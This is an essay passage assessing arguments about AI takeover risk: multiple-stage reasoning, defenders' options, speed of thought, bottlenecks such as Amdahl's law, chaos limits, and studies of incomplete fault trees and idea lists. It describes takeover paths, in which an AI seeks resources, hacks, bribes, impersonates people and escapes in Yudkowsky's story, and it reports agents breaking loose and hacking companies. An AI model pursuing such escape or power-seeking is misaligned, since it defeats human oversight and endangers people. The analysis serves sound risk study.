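- They forget that the probability of a later stage has to assume that every earlier stage has happened. A world in which Trump has won four stages is one in which he is a stronger candidate than Silver thought.
- They leave out other routes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.
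- They choose middling probabilities for each stage, because anything near 100% sounds overconfident. By listing enough stages, they can then make almost anything look unlikely.

The first mistake can have a large effect. Suppose a future AI is equally likely to be strong, passing each of six steps 95% of the time, or weak, passing each 65% of the time. The average chance of passing each step is 80%, and multiplying the six figures gives 26%. But a strong AI passes all six steps 74% of the time and a weak one 8%, so the true chance of passing all six is 41%. After watching the AI pass five steps, we should give it a 91% chance of passing the sixth, because by then it is probably strong.

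Leaving out other routes also matters, because anyone who multiplies in the probability of a step that isn't required will underestimate the danger. The Effective Altruism Forum essay includes centralization among its assumptions, but a takeover by many separate AI systems would be no better for us than a takeover by one. The rapid self-improvement that Thorstad criticizes may also be unnecessary in some scenarios, since an AI could gather power gradually without it.

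These are all ways of doing the calculation badly, and they give no reason to avoid it. But Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned like this and recommends that nobody else do so. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his figures had been conditional all along, that he had left out other routes because he thought one was by far the most likely, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, who recalled that its top forecasters had used the method all the time.

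Another commenter thought Kaufman might still have made a mistake. Kaufman's estimates gave roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make many of the later steps more likely. Adjusting for this about 30 times in a row is hard, even for someone who knows they should.

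*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* argues that people can also make an event look too likely by listing many ways it could happen and giving each a modest probability. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If the right figure is 1% each, the total is about 10%. People find it hard to tell 5% from 1% when they are imagining something that has never happened.

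Neither mistake changes what someone needs to justify being very confident of disaster. If a single route to disaster has six necessary steps, its chance of success is above 90% only if the steps average more than 98% each. A person that confident of an AI disaster needs either very strong reasons for every step or many routes that do not fail together.

### Options that belong to the defenders

In takeover stories, the AI also tends to have all the unexpected ideas. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists the gaps she sees in the usual argument, several of which concern what people could do. She argues that we should compare an advanced AI with people who have good AI tools of their own. For example, an AI that made pictures in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster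 than someone using the picture-making software of 2022.

Grace also thinks the usual argument exaggerates what a single clever mind can do. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. An AI somewhat smarter than any person would still be competing with societies that have pooled their knowledge for centuries. It might also have no legal rights, no wages and few people who trusted it.

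Grace then applies the argument to corporations. They pursue goals, their goals differ from ours, and they can do far more than any individual, so it seems they should have destroyed us by now. Someone could reply that corporations consist of people, or that they aren't smart enough. She answers that the argument about AI should then include those differences as premises, because without them it would apply to corporations too.

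Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue more broadly that stories about AI leave out obstacles. They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast society changes more than progress in AI will. For example, even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years. They then ask how to make testing faster, because they don't want the obstacle to end the discussion.

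Kapoor and colleagues complain that many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, ignore such bottlenecks and treat superintelligence as all-powerful. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing it down. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defenses, of which alignment, the effort to give AI systems acceptable goals, is only one. They call society's resilience the most neglected. The blog post *Set Sail For Fail?*, on Nintil, similarly says that the odds of AI winning a confrontation with humanity "are not fixed".

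Yudkowsky and Soares answer that unlisted options help defenders only if they think of them in time. Their book argues that once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, our methods for keeping it safe have to work on the first try, because if they failed, no one would be left to try something else. A hostile AI could also avoid some of the delays that honest users face, such as waiting for a regulator to approve clinical trials, but it would still have to wait for anything that is physically slow.

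Grace accepts part of this answer. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat people at drawing on humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

Much depends on how gradually AI systems become dangerous. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that there is a long stretch between being powerless and being able to defeat everyone. They place Microsoft in that stretch because nobody could easily shut it down, but it couldn't take over the world. If AI systems spend years there, people will have time to notice problems and develop defenses that aren't on today's lists. If they pass through it in weeks, or hide what they can do, most of those defenses will come too late.

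### "It will think of something"

If a superintelligent AI can always find a way around any obstacle, then no obstacle counts against the danger. When someone names a defense, the reply is that the AI will get around it by a method nobody can imagine. But one could just as well answer every threat by saying that humanity will think of something, so this kind of argument doesn't support either side.

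Yudkowsky's idea of strong uncontainability is that an AI could win by means we wouldn't understand. Nintil objects that anyone who accepts this as an axiom has little reason to examine particular scenarios or defenses. The post argues that we need bounds on what an AI could do, and that we have some. The householder who couldn't understand an air conditioner was missing some physics, whereas we roughly know the laws of physics. We can also foresee that an AI with hostile plans would try to get resources and protect itself, probably starting with hacking, bribery and impersonation.

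Yudkowsky accepts some bounds, as his example of lead and gold shows, so the complaint applies better to careless versions of his argument. Bounds also don't remove the danger. Nintil sets aside advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and still finds "plenty of risk" in an AI that has only fast reactions, an excellent memory and better strategic planning than ours.

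More generally, Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong. They say it makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence. When today's systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is very little evidence about the systems' real motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence. They also object that one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. Barnett and both colleagues run an AI company, Mechanize, and say that their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

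Their criticism is mostly about what AI systems will want, but it also applies to unlisted options. Nobody can test whether a superintelligence would find a winning plan until one exists, and by then it may be too late to use the result. The claim that it would find one is therefore hard to check, but it could still be true. The claim that we would survive is just as hard to check in advance, so great confidence in either claim should arouse suspicion.

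Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents seem to count against anyone who expected AI systems to stay where their developers put them, but they are consistent with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who had predicted a period in which AI systems could resist control in some circumstances and people could learn from the problems. Since both sides can explain the incidents, they are weak evidence about which side is right. A better test would require each side to state beforehand what it expects the next few generations of AI systems not to do.

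### Counting the options in a large space

Nearly all real-world options are useless, so counting them proves little, as the calculation with *n* and *q* showed. Yudkowsky replied that a capable planner doesn't choose at random, and one of his critics provides some of the best support for that reply.

*Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, compares several bad arguments that rely on the size of a space of possibilities. One is the creationist argument that evolution is impossible because the odds against a working protein forming by chance are something like one in 10^77. This argument fails because evolution doesn't assemble each protein from nothing. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so one is fairly easy to reach from the other. Things that work tend to resemble other things that work, and a process that keeps small improvements can find them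 in a space far too large to search exhaustively.

Gyges uses this to argue against the claim that AI systems will almost certainly have goals hostile to ours. He reads the claim as assuming that developers pick at random from a vast space of possible minds, when in fact they start from human data and earlier systems. But an AI could likewise start from plans that have worked before and improve them.

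According to Gyges, the important question is whether the space is smooth enough to climb. Evolution can go up a slope by small steps, but it can't jump up a cliff. On a smooth slope, a partly successful plan would bring a planner closer to its goal, show it what to change and leave it free to try again. Breaking into a computer is often like this, since a failed attempt sets the attacker back little and may reveal something useful. Taking over the world seems less so, because people who noticed a failed attempt would probably try to shut the AI down. The AI could practice parts of its plan separately or rehearse the whole thing in a simulation, but a rehearsal helps only as far as the simulation matches the real world.

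## Whether faster thought makes better plans

An AI that thought much faster than people could use the extra time to look for options that people's lists leave out. Speed alone would therefore seem to give it better plans than ours, but how much better depends on what limits the plans. Sometimes the limit is a lack of thought, but it can also be a missing fact or the time it takes to grow cells or build a factory.

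### A mind like ours, only faster

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes three kinds of superhuman mind. A speed superintelligence is a mind like ours that runs much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom thinks that any of the three could eventually lead to the others. A fast mind might, for example, spend a few centuries of its own time designing a better one. But speed alone may not be enough for that, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still not learn algebra.

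A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would do a year's worth of human thinking in under nine hours, but the rest of the world would seem very slow to it.

| Speed compared with a person | Time needed for a year of thought | How long a one-day wait would seem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 37 days | 10 days |
| 100 times | 3.7 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 times | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 10 million times | 3.2 seconds | 27,000 years |

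The figure of 10 million comes from dividing the rate at which a processor's clock ticks, about a billion times a second, by the rate at which a neuron can fire, roughly 100 times a second. This ratio is a poor measure of thinking speed because a tick and a firing do different amounts of work. The brain's billions of neurons all operate at once, so a computer may need an enormous number of ticks to match what they do in a moment. Heat is another problem, since faster chips produce more of it.

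Output is a better measure. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that AI systems read and wrote 10 to 100 times as fast as people, taking a couple of seconds to read a page and about 20 to write one. He added that larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and that the two effects had roughly canceled out.

Even a real thousandfold gain in speed may improve a plan less than one might expect. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that checked every line would need about 35 times as much work for each extra move it looked ahead. Thinking 1,000 times faster would let it see about two moves further, one by each player. Two moves can decide a game, and good chess programs would gain more than two because they discard most lines early. A planner's method of searching can therefore matter as much as its speed.

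### People as slow as plants

Andrew Critch uses the speed of AI to get around the problem of short lists. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, he says people often ask him for a single story of how AI could go wrong. They think of a way to prevent that story and decide there is no risk, until he gives them another. So he now starts with a slow-motion video of people at a station as a train stops, in which almost nobody seems to move. He then asks his listeners to imagine a year in which AI systems make decisions 10 million times faster than we do. That year would be 10 million years to the AI systems, and we would seem like plants to them.

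Critch tried the comparison on about 30 people and showed the video to about half of them. Those who saw it spent considerably more time coming up with their own ideas of how things could go wrong. This informal trial doesn't show that the video made anyone's estimate of the risk more accurate. The video prompted people to list dangers but not obstacles, so it could easily have replaced one short list with another.

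A commenter worried that the video would make people forget how slowly physical things happen. Thinking 100 times faster would not make a military drone fly 100 times faster, and flying that fast would take at least 10,000 times as much energy, because the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed. Another commenter estimated from the camera's frame rate that the video was slowed by a factor of only about 26. If so, people would look like statues even to an AI that was far less than 10 million times faster than us.

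### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is told from the faster thinkers' point of view. They live on an Earth where the average person would have an IQ of 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein.

One night, stars start changing brightness, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars are scattered across the galaxy, but the changes reach Earth in perfect sequence, so people take them for a message in binary code. The message stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. By then people have worked out that the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell.

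Scientists spend years studying the grid and develop two main theories. In one, it shows objects in five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It looks like the same five-dimensional objects after they have moved slightly, and nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid, after another ten years, shows how the motions are changing, and physicists have to revise their equations. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

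The grids turn out to be something like frames of a video, sent by aliens who live far more slowly than people. Our universe is apparently a simulation on the aliens' computer. People pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, break into the aliens' computers and trick one alien into mixing some vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture builds tiny machines, which build better ones. The time from first conversation to escape is half a billion years for the people and three days for the aliens.

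Yudkowsky concludes that people get very little out of what they see. He claims that an ideally rational superintelligence "hooked up to a webcam" would be directly considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He reasons that our whole civilization would think of it given ten years to study each frame.

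He accepts that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data. One more bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability. But he thinks this limit is far beyond anything people have achieved, and he compares it to the power of a supernova, which is finite but still far too great for a fireproof suit to withstand. In his view, skeptics wrongly assume that the limit must be close to what they are used to.

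The story has some weaknesses as an argument about speed. Its people are numerous and brilliant as well as fast, so it combines all three of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence. Half a billion years in three days is also a speedup of about 60 billion times, thousands of times more than even the comparison of transistors and neurons suggests. And to escape, the people read the aliens' physics papers, learn from their experiments and use their laboratories, so they don't rely on thought alone.

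### What a falling apple leaves open

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied to the claim about the apple in 2023, agreeing that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames. The first frame rules out every world that doesn't contain such an image. In the second frame, the apple may have turned slightly, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. With a third frame, the AI can notice that the apple is speeding up. But the gains shrink quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

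In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side in a video don't visibly move toward each other, so the video seems to count against the theory. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and are half a meter apart, their attraction moves each of them about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. The physicist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

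Many other theories would fit the video just as well. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply speed up unless something stops them. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. To arrive at Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that a body about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple lies out of view. Titotal reveals that both pictures in the article, an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics programs that contain neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

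A little probability theory shows why more thinking would not settle the matter. Suppose that theories A and B give the same probability to everything the camera has recorded. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A over B after the video = odds before × P(video if A) / P(video if B)

The last fraction is 1, so the video doesn't change the odds. Even a mind that studied it for a million years would find no evidence in it either way.

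Thinking can still show that one theory is simpler than another, which affects how likely each is before anyone watches the video. It can also identify a new observation that the theories predict differently. Einstein made a lot of progress this way. He started from the fact that people inside a closed, accelerating spaceship could not easily tell the acceleration from gravity, which is one of the ambiguities titotal lists. But he also had other people's measurements, including evidence that light always travels at the same speed.

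Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would give Newton's theory a high probability and Einstein's a decent one, but Yudkowsky said only that it would be considering Einstein's. This weaker claim is more plausible, but merely considering the right theory would help the AI much less. It would have a long list of possible laws of physics that included the right one, and no way to tell which one that was. Titotal admits that no real AI would be restricted to a few pictures, but an AI that had read every scientific paper would still be stuck in the same way on any question the papers left open.

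### "Thinkism" and the returns to intelligence

Gathering missing facts takes time. In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than people appears in 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He was answering enthusiasts who expected such an AI to work out within hours how proteins fold, order custom proteins by email and have a microscopic machine two days later.

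Kelly thinks these enthusiasts confuse intelligence with work, and he calls their belief that thought alone can solve problems "thinkism". In his view, nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. People would have to run experiments on living things, and those experiments take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would still need a particle collider. A computer could simulate a cell very quickly, but people would have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

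Kelly probably underrates what thought can find in existing data. AlphaFold 2 has since largely solved the problem of predicting proteins' shapes, although it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Sometimes slow thinking does delay progress. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Kelly also tells readers that they can relax because thinkism doesn't work, but an AI could be dangerous without discovering how cells age.

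The CRISPR example comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He rejects both the idea that a superior AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that real-world limits would leave it with little to add. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a task would gain from a bit more intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a laboratory waiting for its mice to grow old gains little by hiring another clever biologist.

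Amodei guesses that five things limit what intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and people take time to respond, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
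- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow things down, at least for an AI that follows the rules.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

He expects all of these limits except the laws of physics to weaken over time as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI might replace a slow animal test with a test on cells, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, about ten times the usual pace. He is open to a larger speed-up but very skeptical of 100 years' progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others and not everything will work the first time.

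A reply in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but this uncertainty isn't evidence that a way exists.

### How much sooner a project would finish

A simple formula gives the effect of a bottleneck, the step that limits a project's overall pace however fast the other steps become. Suppose that people spend a share *p* of a project's time thinking, and the remaining 1 − *p* on everything else. If thinking becomes *k* times faster, it will take *p*/*k* of the original time, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project will take (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of the original time, so

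overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent thinking (*p*) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If thinking takes up half the time we spend on a task, and the rest of the work can't be sped up, a mind 1,000 times faster than ours will finish only about twice as fast as we would. A mind ten times faster will take only slightly longer than that.

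For some projects *p* is tiny. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* points out that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. On those figures *p* is about 0.5%, and an infinitely fast designer would save two days. Amodei says the COVID vaccines took nine months to win approval, when two would arguably have been enough. Faster approval would therefore have saved far more time than faster thinking.

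For other projects *p* is close to 1. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a programmer can often test an idea in seconds. AI research is somewhere in between because researchers have to wait for training runs. Evaluators have begun to measure how much AI speeds up this research. How much faster a fast mind would get things done therefore depends on the project.

### Fewer and better experiments

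The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a fast planner could reduce the amount of other work needed. Amodei says AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each round, so the next round could focus on what matters.

An idealized example shows how much time better-designed tests could save. Suppose that exactly one of 1,048,576 equally likely hypotheses is true, and that every test takes a week. A researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 10,000 years on average. A better researcher designs each test so that half of the remaining hypotheses predict one result and half predict the other, and needs only 20 weeks, because halving 1,048,576 twenty times leaves one. If the researcher can plan all 20 tests in advance and run them at the same time, finding the answer will take one week.

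So thought can replace about 10,000 years of experiments in this example, but not the last week of them. Real savings would usually be much smaller, because few experiments divide the possibilities evenly, results are often unclear, and some tests need equipment that doesn't exist yet. A researcher who left the true hypothesis off the list could also run all 20 tests perfectly and still get a wrong answer.

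An AI could also run simulations, which work best where people already know the rules, as in computer code or a circuit. A simulation of a human cell would be less reliable, because it couldn't include biology that nobody has discovered.

Another option is to run many copies of an AI. *Superintelligence 5* notes that this helps most when a job divides into parts, and that copies lose time communicating. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a bit faster than one. Groups of people benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches. Identical copies would lack that advantage and might all overlook the same option, unless the AI deliberately made them work in different ways.

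In the comments on the guide, the user PhilGoetz argued that adding more thinkers has achieved surprisingly little. By his count, important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. Others suspected that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that many people could have done the first experiments, but later ones required stacking several perfect layers and placing wires at exact points. Nobody in the discussion had strong evidence, and the count depends on which advances are considered important. But a million copies of a good scientist would probably make far fewer than a million times as many discoveries, especially if each new discovery took a harder experiment.

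### How far ahead a planner can see

Fast thinking also does little to extend forecasts of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Let δ be the error in the first measurement and λ the rate at which errors grow. After a time *t* the error will be δe^(λ*t*), where e is about 2.718. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The forecast will stop being useful at the time *T* when δe^(λ*T*) = Δ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

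*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

*T* is the predictability horizon, and 1/λ is the error-growth time, in which an error becomes 2.7 times larger. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides δ by 1,000, which adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about seven error-growth times, to the horizon. If errors grow 2.7-fold every day, instruments 1,000 times better will add only about a week, and another 1,000-fold improvement will add only one more. Thinking speed does not appear in the formula. A faster computer could finish the forecast sooner and with fewer rounding errors, but it could not recover details that nobody had measured.

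*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this to argue that some abilities have a low ceiling. In 1814, the mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. Heninger and Johnson answer that every measurement has some error, and that chaos eventually makes even atomic-scale uncertainty matter. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig) reports that, according to simulations, the atmosphere itself limits forecasts to about two weeks. The formula probably overestimates how far ahead weather can be predicted, because tiny disturbances grow especially fast where warm, moist air is rising.

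Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might also make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that during an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the brain's activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely would allow ten more doublings, which would extend a forecast by only three to five seconds. But seizures are the clearest case, and researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic. People are also predictable in many ways that matter to a manipulator. For example, a con artist can rely on many victims wanting to get rich without predicting what they will be thinking at a particular moment.

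### Control without prediction

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a companion article, argues that chaos limits a player's skill because nobody can predict the ball's path for more than about a dozen bounces. Commenters objected strongly, pointing out that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it to them. One claimed that these players can play for days without losing a ball. The article itself describes this strategy, which keeps the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table.

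The objection is good, and it applies far beyond pinball. A planner can often choose a plan that doesn't depend on a long forecast. People build roofs without knowing what the weather will be in a month. An AI seeking power might likewise gather money and computers, which would be useful in almost any future.

The planner can also keep correcting course. The same commenter says that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a tokamak, an experimental fusion machine, is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast, unsophisticated control systems hold it in place. A Japanese laboratory built a robot that wins at rock-paper-scissors without guessing its opponent's move. It tracks the person's hand with a high-speed camera and reacts before the person can notice.

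Speed directly helps with correcting errors, and a machine may gain more from fast correction than from foresight. But AI Impacts points out that corrections have to arrive faster than errors grow, and have to act on the same things the errors disturb. A tokamak's control system has sensors and magnets around the gas. An AI trying to steer a country would have much weaker instruments, and people would be trying to steer the country too. The AI would also start to lose control of any chaotic system it could no longer reach.

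The commenter listed nine ways to get a high pinball score without playing well, such as paying a professional, using magnets or reprogramming the machine. Calculations about bouncing balls don't rule these out. These methods, like bribing the referee in Yudkowsky's chess example, show that a limit on one way of reaching a goal may not limit the others.

### Where speed would count

A faster mind with the same facts and quality of thought as ours will usually plan better than we do, because it can consider more options, check them more carefully and choose better tests. But a mind 1,000 times faster would not necessarily make plans 1,000 times better or carry them out 1,000 times sooner. Its advantage will be greatest where it can get results quickly or where it faces a slower opponent.

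A commenter on Critch's post imagines a war or business rivalry in which one side gets only four days a year. People would be in roughly that position in a conflict with an AI that thought 100 times faster than they did. Both sides would have to wait for a factory to be built, but the AI would get the equivalent of four days to think during each one-hour meeting its opponents held.

Another commenter suggests that a fast AI could talk to thousands of people at once, giving each its full attention and checking facts before every sentence. It could earn money from many jobs and hire people to do physical work. Its speed would still be limited partly by how quickly people answered and acted.

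How much this would slow an AI down depends on its surroundings. Nintil says that an AI would be little threat if it took a year to decide on each step, but that a capable AI could also do little from a data center in the Amazon jungle or in 17th-century London. It would have far more to work with in a society where people rent computers almost anonymously and deal with one another through screens. When people put a laboratory, factory or weapon under computer control, they remove some of the waiting and so raise *p*.

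## How incomplete people's lists are

Extra time to search helps a planner most when its rivals have overlooked many options. In the 1970s, psychologists began measuring how much people overlook, using ordinary problems such as a car that won't start and a campus without enough parking. They found that people miss most of the worthwhile possibilities and underestimate how much they have missed. It is less clear how far these findings apply to people judging an AI.

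### The car that won't start

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of how people treat a shortened list. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips that started late because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each branch of a fault tree. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh, "all other problems", for any cause not named. Some students saw a tree with only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". All the students read instructions saying that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

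The 93 students with the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and put another 7.8 under "other". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 under "other", six times as many as the first group, but they put 14.0. Slovic and colleagues, describing the study in 1980, wrote that what was out of sight "was effectively out of mind".

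Even 14.0 overstates how much the students allowed for the missing causes. Their answers had to add up to 100, so a student who ignored the missing branches and scaled up all the remaining answers in proportion would still have raised "other" to 12.8.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people ignored the gap | "Other" as people judged it | "Other" with full allowance |
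|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and accounts of their performance differ. Slovic and colleagues call them "almost as insensitive" to the missing branches as lay people. According to some later summaries, the mechanics made half the adjustment they should have, and other people did much worse. The figures are closer to the later summaries. The mechanics' estimate for "other" rose by 41% of the amount it should have, compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. But only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the short one, so chance may explain some of the difference.

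The figures for "full allowance" come from other people's guesses, not from repair records. With the full tree, the mechanics blamed the battery for 41 of every 100 delays and the students blamed it for 26, so at least one group was far from the true figure. People may also assign too many delays to a cause because it has its own branch. If so, the students with the full tree overrated the starting system and the ignition, and the students with the short tree were less wrong than they appear. The study still shows that people's answers depend on how the tree is drawn, when they shouldn't.

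In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This fairly directly supports the view that a short list of dangers makes the whole danger look smaller. It doesn't show whether a short list of safeguards would make safety look less likely, though that seems a reasonable guess.

Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened, such as a leak of radioactive waste from a salt mine, and their lists have gaps too. Slovic and colleagues describe the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables for the safety systems ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. People remember these cases because something went wrong, so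 they don't show how often engineers leave out something important. Browns Ferry is still a reason not to feel safe from AI just because there are several defenses against it, since they may all fail for the same reason.

### Two or three good ideas out of 25

The students in the car study worked from a list someone else had made. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarizes six years of experiments in which people made their own lists. Charles Gettys ran the experiments at the University of Oklahoma with money from the US Navy.

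In one task, students played representatives on a committee that had to solve the university's parking shortage. They had unlimited time and wrote down every idea that came to mind, good or bad. The researchers pooled the ideas and sorted them into a tree of general approaches and variations. Other people then rated the ideas, and the best one scored 100 points.

The average student wrote 11.2 ideas. Only 4.4 of them had a positive rating, and two or three scored above 45 points, Gettys's threshold for a serious candidate. The pooled tree contained 25 ideas that good, though elsewhere he gives figures between 20 and 40. Sixty-three percent of the students suggested a high-rise parking lot, which was getting a lot of attention in the student newspaper. Only 7% suggested improving the local trolley and transit systems, the top-rated idea, and no other idea in the top ten occurred to more than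 10%.

Money made little difference. In a follow-up, some students could earn up to a dollar for each good idea, and others earned 50 cents for each idea of any quality. The second group did somewhat better, but everyone still came up with about two or three good ideas.

The researchers also asked students how many good ideas they had failed to think of. The median answers were 2.5 to 3, and in another study four to five, when more than 20 remained. Gettys concludes that the students believed they had thought of nearly everything worth considering, and says people feel "fat and happy" about their lists when they should feel "thin and worried". Whether the students believed this depends on how many of their own ideas they thought were good. If they realized that only two or three were, they believed they had found between a third and a half of the good ideas. If they thought all eleven were,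 they believed they had found 70 or 80 percent. The true share was about 10 percent, so they were too confident either way.

People can miss nine tenths of the good ideas and still make a good decision. The high-rise lot that most students suggested scored 77.5 points, so a student with a short list could often recommend something fairly close to the best. A short list is less of a problem for someone who needs one good plan than for someone who has to guard against every possibility, as people defending themselves against an AI would often have to.

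### Experts

Experts may list no more possibilities than amateurs. A doctoral student named Mehle gave written descriptions of broken-down cars to mechanics from the university's motor pool and to undergraduates who knew something about cars. The mechanics suggested an average of 3.36 possible causes per car and the undergraduates 3.43, while the combined lists averaged 17.8. Both groups also thought their lists were much more complete than they were. If everyone's estimates had been right, the probabilities of the causes in the combined lists would have added up to 5.04, but they can't exceed 1. Mehle could not compare the quality of the lists, though, and the mechanics may have named likelier causes.

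Gettys used a task about college majors to score lists in a better way. People saw which courses a student had taken and listed the majors the student might have. The researchers used 166,858 enrollment records to calculate how likely each major was, and scored each list by the chance that it included the right one. They told people to leave out any major with less than a 2% chance, so a perfect list would have scored 0.906. Juniors and seniors averaged 0.477. Curriculum advisers, who helped students choose courses for a living, averaged 0.506, so their lists left out the right major about half the time.

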